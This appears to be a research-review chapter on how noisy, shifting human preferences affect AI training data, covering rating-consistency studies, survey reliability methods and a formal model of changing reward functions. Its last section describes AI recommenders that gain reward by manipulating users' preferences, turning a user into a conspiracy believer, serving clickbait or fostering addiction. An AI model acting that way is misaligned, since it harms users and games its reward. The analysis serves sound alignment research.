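The other three pairs are a better test because a researcher judged the two prompts in each pair to be equivalent. Ratings of the two prompts still differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of cases, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In one pair, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems by manipulating boron, but one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated one prompt 100 for harmfulness and the other 0. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in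 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Wording seems to matter more when harm is hard to judge, but the evidence is limited to three pairs, and only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt.

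| Kind of answer | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

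All 44 cases were selected because the ratings disagreed, so the 57% is a share of disagreements. It does not mean that most ratings in PRISM, or even most repeated ones, are non-attitudes. The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classed all 18 disagreements about greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from the criteria.

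Some of these ratings may have differed for good reason, because the filters required the same prompt, response and model, but not the same earlier conversation. One person twice thanked a model for advice and got the same reply, which began "You're welcome!" They scored it 100 one time and 50 the other. If the advice was better on one occasion, both scores could be sincere.

Inattention is a simpler explanation, since people who rate many chatbot replies probably don't think hard about each "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistency varies with wording and content, and that it persists among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. A few careless workers are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but careful people also have careless moments, most likely on dull items. Developers should ignore the scores for greetings whichever explanation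 is right. The explanation matters more for the Kanye West reply, because a careful second rating would help if the labeller was distracted, but would not settle the question if she was torn between calling the reply balanced and calling it evasive.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labelling tasks involve clear differences in quality, and limit their claim to judgements that are ambiguous or depend on values. Their PRISM cases do little to support even this limited claim, because only 4 of the 44 concerned value-laden content, while 26 were generic or factual. Both datasets also use scores instead of the pairwise choices common in RLHF. The researchers accept that comparing two concrete outputs can be a more direct task, and the gambling experiments show that results from one format may not carry over to another.

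### Whether the inconsistency averages out

Random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry already account for variable answers by treating each choice as probabilistic. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks *A* in 75% of contexts, training on a weak preference for *A* can be reasonable. But they object that such a model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to an irrelevant feature of the question.

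The standard model does fairly well when labellers with no preference simply guess. Suppose 30% of labellers prefer *A* and pick it 90% of the time, while the other 70% have no view and pick at random. Response *A* then wins 62% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.49 instead of the 2.2 that the first group alone would give. The ranking is still right, and more data will make it more certain, but training favours *A* less strongly than the labellers who prefer it would want.

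Averaging cannot remove an effect that pushes most people the same way. If Tversky and Kahneman had asked a million people about lives saved, they would have estimated very precisely the answer to that wording only. In the PluriHarms ratings, many individuals scored the two software prompts very differently, but the differences mostly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and recruiting more raters would probably leave much of that gap in place. The gap may not be an error, since raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts.

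Ghafouri and colleagues offer a second reason to doubt that errors cancel. For each person and each harm theme, such as privacy, they calculated an inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected if the same number of their ratings were drawn at random. People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. When the researchers removed people with high ratios, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

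However, this ratio compares ratings of different prompts and uses no repeated answers. A person could rate five privacy prompts at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, in order of severity, and give the same scores next month. Their standards would be perfectly stable, but their ratio could well be high. Someone who gives all five prompts 90 would have a ratio of zero and a high average. The measure may therefore produce part of the link between consistency and severity. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters when few people vote, but they don't show that the removed ratings were noise. The researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

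### Asking again after the first question has had an effect

Repeating some questions is an obvious and cheap check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. For a task with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would catch people who answer at random, but not the student who chose one bet three times and priced the other higher three times. Retests of moral choices miss the same kind of inconsistency if they keep the wording fixed. A more demanding version of the proposal therefore adds reworded questions. The researchers also recommend letting people answer "unsure", which is particularly useful for non-attitudes because a second question can't recover a view that someone doesn't have.

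Asking someone about a preference may change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form. It cites research showing that people come to value what they have chosen more and what they rejected less, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Developers have the most reason to recheck weak preferences, but these are also the most likely to have been altered by the first round of feedback. If someone gives the same answer in March and April, they may have held that preference before March or formed it when they were first asked.

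Repetition can make people more consistent. Slovic reports that economists tried for years to eliminate preference reversals with higher stakes and clearer instructions, and finally succeeded in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried persuasion, interviewing 11 of the students who had played for real money and explaining the contradiction to them with increasing pressure. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only after the experimenter showed them how they could be made to lose all their points by trading the bets back and forth. Two refused, and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

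It is hard to tell whether the nine who changed had discovered what they wanted or had learned what the experimenter would accept. People seem to learn better from real outcomes than from an insistent interviewer, because outcomes give them information about the options themselves. But any procedure that changes how people answer, including asking for their reasons, helps shape the preference it records.

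Discussing research on how people value the environment, Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should work as architects who help people build a defensible view, not as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who explain treatments inevitably help to form their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously but without domination. Developers who ask people repeatedly are in a similar position. They can vary the wording and the form of answer, record both with each response, and give more weight to a preference that stays the same across these changes than to one that people merely repeat. When the answers still conflict, developers have to decide which way of asking was fairest and justify that choice by something other than the answers it produced.

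## Telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

A person who answers the same question differently in March and April may have changed their mind, or their answers may vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Preference drift is a change over time in what a person or population prefers, as distinct from this random variation.

Developers need to tell a changed preference from a noisy answer because the remedies conflict. Suppose someone's preference never changes, but they pick the option they like better only 88% of the time. A developer who relies on their latest answer will be wrong 12% of the time, while one who takes the majority of five answers will be wrong only about 1.4% of the time. But if the person changed their mind after the third answer, the majority will probably reflect their old preference.

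People's answers vary even on everyday matters. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) found in a controlled experiment that people rate the same items differently when asked repeatedly. They argue that recommender-system researchers should treat a rating as a probability distribution instead of a single score.

### Why two sessions are not enough

Suppose 70% of the answers in a single session favour *A* over *B*. Everyone might pick *A* 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always pick *A* while the other 30% always pick *B*. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives a gap of 0.85 between the scores of *A* and *B* in both cases, and collecting more answers from new people in the same session would not distinguish them.

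Asking the same people again helps. If everyone picks *A* 70% of the time, a person's two answers match in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. If 70% of people always pick *A* and the rest never do, the two answers always match. Between these extremes, the match rate is 0.58 + 2*V*, where *V* is the variance across people in the probability of picking *A*.

This calculation assumes that nobody changed their mind between the sessions. Now suppose that half of the people prefer *A*, half prefer *B*, and 82% of them give the same answer in both sessions. They may all have kept their preferences and picked the option they like less 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Or they may all have answered without error, and 18% changed sides. A third session separates these explanations:

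| | Sessions 1 and 2 | Sessions 2 and 3 | Sessions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, 10% random errors | 82% agree | 82% agree | 82% agree |
| No errors, 18% change sides between sessions | 82% agree | 82% agree | 70% agree |

When people answer the same question in two sessions, changes of mind make their answers agree less often as the time between sessions grows, although a few people switch twice and return to their original answer. Random errors don't accumulate, so they reduce agreement by the same amount however far apart the sessions are.

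The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into a formula in 1969. His method uses correlations between the answers in different sessions, and splits them into two parts. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people and not from error. Stability, *s*, is the correlation between people's true positions at two times. Heise's model implies that

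$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

where *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between answers in sessions 1 and 2, and so on. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}, \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}$$

Two sessions give only one correlation, which depends on two unknowns, reliability and stability. A correlation of 0.72 could mean a reliability of 0.72 with no change, perfect reliability with a stability of 0.72, or anything in between. If a third session gives *r*<sub>23</sub> = 0.72 and *r*<sub>13</sub> = 0.648, then reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.8 and stability is 0.9 over each interval. R Documentation's *heise*, the manual page for software that applies the method, lists one reliability coefficient and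 three stability coefficients for three waves of data, including a stability coefficient for the whole period.

Converse's surveys of political opinion fit the same scheme. In Heise's terms, Converse found that *r*<sub>13</sub> equals *r*<sub>23</sub>, so stability between the first two surveys is 1 and all the inconsistency counts as error.

The formula assumes that reliability is the same in every session, that errors in one session are unrelated to errors in another, and that a person's position in session 1 affects session 3 only through their position in session 2. People who remember an earlier answer and repeat it can therefore appear more reliable than they are. Temporary changes can make people appear less reliable than they are. Suppose many people lose their jobs after the first survey and find work again before the third, so that *r*<sub>12</sub> and *r*<sub>23</sub> are 0.6 but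 *r*<sub>13</sub> is 0.9. The formula gives a reliability of only 0.4, although everyone reported their situation correctly. It also gives a stability of 1.5, which should alert the researcher because it is impossible, but milder cases would not produce an impossible value.

Something similar happened in a large American survey that questioned the same people three times. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, found that unemployment status and hours worked were less reliable than most other facts about work, which they attribute to the recession's effects on people's lives. The method would also class the teacher who wants technical answers for herself and simple ones for her pupils as an unreliable respondent, because it separates out only lasting change and counts the effects of hidden context as unreliability.

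These surveys also show how much noise to expect. In *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, Hout and Hastings (2012) applied Heise's model to 265 questions, and only 80 had a reliability above 0.85. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites average reliabilities of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for other questions in the same survey. In Hout and Hastings' later study, 15 questions scored below 0.40, most of them about discrimination and racial stereotypes. A researcher who asks about values should therefore expect many answers to change even if nobody's views do.

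### Ten sessions of choosing who gets a kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how consistently people answer the kind of moral questions that researchers use to train AI. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered 60 questions about which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the repeated questions harder to recognise.

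The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the answers of the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions. In the larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the number of elderly relatives who depended on them, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and their weight. Average response stability was 99.0%, 99.4% and 99.6% on three repeated questions with an answer that almost everyone accepted, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on three contested questions.

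In one contested question, participants chose between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent relative, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years and had none. They chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. If each participant had chosen at random with that probability, average response stability over 20 presentations would have been about 59%. It was actually 86.4%, which shows that most participants had a leaning of their own and that the near-even split came mainly from disagreement between them.

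These averages could all occur without anyone's preferences changing. In a Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for two patients differ by 4.6 picks the higher-scoring patient 99% of the time, and this falls to 87% if the scores differ by 1.9. Those two differences could produce the results for both types of question while staying fixed for the whole fortnight.

People differed in how firm their answers were. Depending on the contested question, 15 to 23 people always gave the same answer, while eight or nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 55 people, not 52.) If everyone had the same 87% chance of giving their usual answer each time, 6% to 25% of them would have been perfectly consistent, depending on how many sessions they completed. The actual share was 27% to 42%, so the averages combine people with settled views and people whose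 answers were close to random.

Carelessness explains little of the inconsistency. In the larger study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on any repeated question. On each of the three contested questions, they took a median of 8 seconds to give an answer that differed from their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds to give their usual choice.

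The difficulty of the decision is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate the weight they gave each characteristic, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the contested questions, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers point out that someone with nearly equal scores may be indifferent, and can therefore pick different patients on different days while still having a consistent strategy. Such indifference matters more here than in a choice of snack, because the result affects the patients.

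The researchers also looked for changes in how people made decisions across all 60 questions. They trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched on 79.6% of pairs on average. Predictions from models of different people matched on 73.4%, but the comparison is uneven because each of those models was trained on all of a person's sessions rather than one.

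Sixty choices are too few to reveal a person's rule exactly, so some of this disagreement would arise even if nobody changed. To estimate how much, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule that always favours the patient who has waited longer, then breaks ties by the number of dependents and further factors. Models trained on different sessions of these answers agreed on 88.6% of pairs, so about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement within real people could come from limited data alone.

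Boerstler and colleagues treat the remaining 9 points as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the fixed rule never makes an error. A person with unchanging weights who sometimes picks the lower-scoring patient would also give each session's model slightly different data, and agreement would fall below 88.6%. To support the claim of change, the researchers would need a second baseline with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise.

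### A larger study over fewer sessions

Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with far more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and 132 of those completed five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and five sessions took just over eight days. Each patient now had eight characteristics, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats, and each of these appeared twice per session.

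Average instability (100% minus response stability) ranged from 6% to 20% across the repeated comparisons. It was lowest when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient.

These percentages are easy to misread. Someone who always has an 88% chance of choosing patient *A* has an instability of 12%, but two of their answers to the same question will differ 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). Someone who answers ten times by tossing a coin will have an average instability of about 38%, not 50%, because the more common side makes up about 62% of ten tosses on average. An instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure chance.

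Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was greater when people found a comparison harder, considered more characteristics, or took longer to answer. These links show that the instability has a pattern, but not that preferences changed. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts more random variation when two scores are close.

To look for changes in people's reasoning, the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and measured model stability, the agreement between two sessions' models beyond what chance would produce:

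$$MS = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here *p<sub>obs</sub>* is the share of 10,000 random comparisons on which the two models agree, and *p<sub>exp</sub>* is the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 85% and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. The researchers then divided people at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
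|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Increasing reliance on the most important characteristic |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many characteristics throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many characteristics throughout, with shifting weights |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models look most like fixed but noisy choosers, since their answers varied while their estimated weights stayed much the same. The first two rows give better evidence of change, because a fixed chooser would not come to rely more and more on one characteristic. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been working out what mattered to them, or may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the change if people were learning and ignore it if they were tired,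 but cannot tell which from their choices alone.

The evidence of shifting weights for the 153 people in the last row is weaker than it appears. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and model shift, which is the running total of squared changes in a person's weights from each session to the next. Because squares cannot be negative, this total never falls, and errors in estimating the weights would make it grow even if the person never changed.

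To divide people into groups, the researchers rank them by model stability, adding each person's scores for pairs of consecutive sessions instead of averaging them. Someone with five sessions has four scores, while someone with three has two. Unless the researchers corrected for this, which the paper does not mention, people who completed fewer sessions would be more likely to count as unstable.

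#### How much the time trends add

Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested how well it predicted the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and preference models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

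People with fixed preferences who sometimes choose against them would produce the same result. If someone picks their preferred patient 88% of the time, no model can predict more than 88% of their choices in the long run. If one group followed its preferences 95% of the time and another 79%, the best possible accuracy for the two groups would differ by 16 points even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers had also sorted people partly by how often they contradicted themselves, so the least stable group was almost bound to be harder to predict.

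Trends over time are more informative, because someone with fixed preferences and a constant amount of noise in their answers would be as predictable next week as today. The study found two such trends, the first being that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the value and the figure both show a decline.) The decline is statistically significant but small, and it combines pairs of sessions from different people. People who left longer gaps between sessions may also have been less consistent for other reasons.

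The other trend is that prediction errors for the least stable group rose with time when the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. The rise was significant for three of the four training sessions. Based on the paper's appendix, and assuming the regression uses natural logarithms, this group's errors for models trained on the first session grew by about 4 percentage points between the first batch of ten later questions and the end of the fifth session. Errors for the most stable group grew by about 2 points. The two groups were already about 10 points apart at the start, so noise seems to have mattered considerably more than drift over a little more than a week.

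Even the growing error may not be drift, because tired or bored participants could have answered later questions more carelessly. The study's design offers a way to check. Each repeated comparison appeared twice per session, and a session lasted about 22 minutes, so few people would have changed their moral views between the two presentations. Disagreement within a session therefore estimates the noise, and any extra disagreement between sessions suggests change. If *w* is the rate of disagreement within sessions and *b* the rate between them, the share of people whose leaning reversed from one session to the other is

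$$f = \frac{b - w}{1 - 2w}$$

If answers differ on 21% of pairs both within and between sessions, *f* is zero and noise explains all the disagreement. If they differ on 10% of pairs within a session but 21% between sessions, about 14% of people reversed their leaning. Comparing sessions further apart would then show whether those reversals lasted or were passing moods. If people grew more careless, *w* would rise.

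Keswani and colleagues do not report these two rates separately. Neither do Boerstler and colleagues, who also showed each repeated question twice per session in their larger study. Keswani and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could calculate the rates. People might remember their first answer within a session, which would make *w* too low and overstate the change, but the shuffled layout reduces that risk.

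### Preferences before and after life events

A week or two is a short time to look for changes of mind. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. They mainly wanted to build a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants notice when a user's preferences have changed, and they needed human data to make the simulated users realistic.

Participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those too. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

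Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The researchers used the 17.5% estimate to set how often life events change the preferences of their simulated users.

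The share of events that qualify depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 69.6% for a one-point move to 6.6% for a four-point move. Three points is a large move on a seven-point scale, but an event qualifies if at least two of its six ratings move that far in either direction. If every rating had a 13% chance of moving three or more points at random, about 18% of events would qualify without having had any effect.

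Whether 13% is realistic depends on how noisy the ratings are, which the paper does not report. A rough estimate might assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and a reliability of 0.67, which is typical for survey questions that are not about facts. If the errors follow a bell curve, noise alone would move a rating by at least three points about 9% of the time, and about the same share of events would qualify. On these assumptions, noise could account for roughly half of the 17.5%.

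Large rating changes tended to occur together, which is some evidence of more than independent noise. In qualifying events, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved by three or more points, compared with about 2.2 if ratings moved independently and at random at the 13% rate. An event that affects several related preferences would produce this pattern, but so would a participant rushing through one of the surveys.

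The study also lacks a comparison with people who had no event. Li and colleagues could have made one using the planned events that participants reported as delayed, postponed or cancelled, but they excluded those events from their estimate. If large changes also followed 17% of cancelled events, the events that did happen would have had little effect. If the figure were 5%, noise would not explain most of the change. The comparison would be imperfect because a cancelled wedding can also change a person's preferences.

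The sample also limits the result, because nearly all participants were under 40 and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. They resemble the people whose judgements developers collect, but they are a poor guide to the general public.

The 52 recurring preferences may be more useful than the events. Participants did not choose these items because they expected them to change, and seven ratings of each are more than enough for Heise's method. Researchers could use the released data to estimate how much of the variation is noise and how much is drift over three months. Li and colleagues do not report this analysis.

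#### Can people predict their own changes?

If people could predict how their preferences will change, a developer could collect those predictions in the first session, and a single round of feedback would be easier to defend. In the first survey of the HorizonBench study, participants predicted how they would rate the 52 preferences every two weeks for the next twelve weeks, and they updated these predictions in later surveys. The paper does not report how accurate the predictions were.

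Economists have reason to expect systematic errors in people's forecasts of their own preferences. Li and colleagues cite research on projection bias, people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they will. They suggest testing for it by checking whether people's forecasts change less over time than their later ratings do.

Noise complicates this test as well. Suppose someone's liking for crowded places stays at 5, and they predict a 5 for every survey. If their ratings are 5, 4, 6, 5, 6 and 4, the forecasts vary less than the ratings, even though the person made no mistake about their future tastes. A better test would check whether ratings move steadily away from the forecasts as the interval grows, by more than they vary between surveys when the preference hasn't changed.

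From the third survey on, participants could explain why a rating differed from their forecast by two points or more. Their explanations may help identify real changes, for instance when someone reports that a new job has made early mornings unpleasant. But people may also find a plausible reason for a random difference, so an explanation is more convincing if the new rating lasts until the next survey.

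## What goes wrong when an AI optimises preferences that can change

Most of the preference changes discussed so far come from outside the AI, such as from a new job or a few days' thought. The problem gets harder when the AI itself causes the change. A video recommender that is rewarded whenever its user is satisfied can get more reward by finding better videos or by changing the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. An ordinary reward function does not distinguish between the two.

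### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of decisions using states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts:

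$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as which videos are available.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes everything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions the AI can take.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ after the AI takes action *a*.
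- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward that the person assigns to that step when in cognitive state θ.

For each version of the person, the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the one that would get the most reward if that version judged every step, including steps taken while the person was in a different state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every version the person could become. Change alone does not create ambiguity. For example, someone's taste in music may shift completely, but if every version of them wants typos corrected, the same spelling checker policy is best for all of them.

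The paper's main example does contain a conflict. Bob can be in his natural state or in an influenced state in which he believes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The payoffs below come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix:

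| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best for both, so it is unclear what the AI should do.

### Rewarding the AI in real time

One way to settle the conflict is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

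$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the person's cognitive state at step *t* (counting from 0), and *H* is the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because they count each click when the user makes it, whatever state the user is in by then.

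If the AI never shows Bob conspiracy theories, it earns 10*H*. If it always shows them, it loses 100 on the first step, while Bob is still his natural self, and gains 100 on each later step, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, it earns 100, compared with 30. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

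The totals over ten steps depend heavily on who judges:

| Who judges the steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob judges all ten | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob judges all ten | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob judges each step as he is at the time | 100 | 800 |

Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob has one bad step followed by nine good ones assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale and that their scores can be added. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a bigger loss. With ten steps to go, any score below −800 for the first exposure would make the AI leave him alone. But influenced Bob could then report bigger gains, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

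An AI that maximises real-time reward can act against a preference that never changes. In another example from the appendix, the person always prefers the AI to do nothing. In the first cognitive state, the person gives inaction a reward of 5 and influence a reward of 0. In the second, they give inaction 25 and influence 20. Over ten steps, an AI that does nothing gets a total reward of 50. An AI that influences the person for nine steps and then stops gets 185, because influence moves the person into the second state, where they score everything higher. A company that maximised satisfaction ratings could have the same problem if its product led people to give higher ratings in general.

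### Optimising the preferences recorded at the start

The alternative closest to one-shot elicitation is to learn the person's reward function at the start and optimise it throughout:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

This looks safer, because the AI gains nothing from making people easier to please later. If the developer records Bob's preferences while he is in his natural state, the AI never shows him conspiracy theories.

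But if the developer records Bob's preferences while he is in the influenced state, the AI always shows him conspiracy theories. Bob may later drift back to his natural state by chance and want the material to stop. The AI still earns 100 under the recorded preferences each time it shows him more, so it continues, and this returns him to the influenced state. This is reward lock-in, in which an AI keeps a person in, or returns them to, the preferences they had when the reward was learned. It can happen without the AI aiming to keep Bob in the influenced state, because doing what he once approved of also changes what he wants.

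Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which the developer of a therapy chatbot learns a reward model from a user called Charlie and then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own.

Their account of this objective is one interpretation of reward modelling, and it fits some systems better than others. Standard RLHF scores one response at a time, so it has no later steps in which to lock anyone in. Its labellers also judge a response after reading it, which gives the language model an incentive to persuade them within that response. The labellers are often not the product's eventual users. Lock-in is more of a concern when developers train a system over long interactions against a fixed model of what users want.

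#### Derek the poet

Optimising a person's original preferences can also make them give those preferences up. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike being one.

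An assistant that optimises Derek's original preferences encourages him to write and keeps encouraging him afterwards. By his new preferences, each step of life as a poet is worth −10, but the assistant does not count this loss because its objective includes only his original preferences. The objective sets no limit on how unhappy he could become, so a policy that is optimal by a person's recorded preferences can be arbitrarily bad by their current ones.

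Carroll and colleagues consider the assistant's behaviour undesirable but acknowledge that readers may disagree. Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, so someone who values ambition over contentment could say that the assistant did its job. The example still shows that an AI can change people even if it optimises only their initial preferences.

### Long and short planning horizons

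A natural response to Bob's case is to make the AI plan less far ahead. To test this, Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference between how the person's reward function changes under the AI's policy and how it would have changed if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy produces such a difference.

Their theorem covers finite, deterministic cases with two cognitive states, where a particular action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person than it could by leaving them unchanged. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the person.

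The proof works because changing the person reduces reward by a fixed amount, *C*, while each later step brings *g* more than it would have otherwise, so the AI makes up the loss after *C*/*g* steps. For Bob, the first exposure reduces reward by 110 (a loss of 100 instead of a gain of 10) and each later step brings 90 more, so the AI makes up the loss during the second step after the exposure. Bob's case is slightly outside the theorem because he reverts when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is the same. The theorem requires only that the changed person gives higher scores, not that they are better off.

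Shorter horizons prevent some influence. An AI trained with a five-step horizon cannot learn a plan that takes twenty steps, and it has no incentive to accept a loss that takes more than five steps to recover. But some influence increases reward immediately. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more reward than real news at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations get less.

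Suppose that showing news to a trusting user earns a reward of 2 per step, while clickbait earns 3 once and reduces the reward at every later step to 1. An AI that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 12 in total, while showing news throughout earns 20. The best policy shows news for nine steps and clickbait on the last, because there are no later steps for the loss of trust to affect.

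YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon may reward a recommender for encouraging habits that take weeks to form. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops serving clickbait and starts encouraging addiction. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence users, so a developer has to work out which kinds of influence are possible in a given product and how long each takes to increase the system's reward.

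### Would regular retraining solve the problem?

If a snapshot of a person's preferences goes out of date, the developer could take another. Carroll and colleagues described an idealised version of this approach, in which the AI makes a new plan at every step using the person's current reward function, as if it were retrained instantly and perfectly.

The result is better for Derek. The assistant still encourages him to become a poet, but it stops once he dislikes the life. A recommender that has served clickbait switches to news once the user is disillusioned. Both systems do damage first, but then adjust to the person's new preferences.

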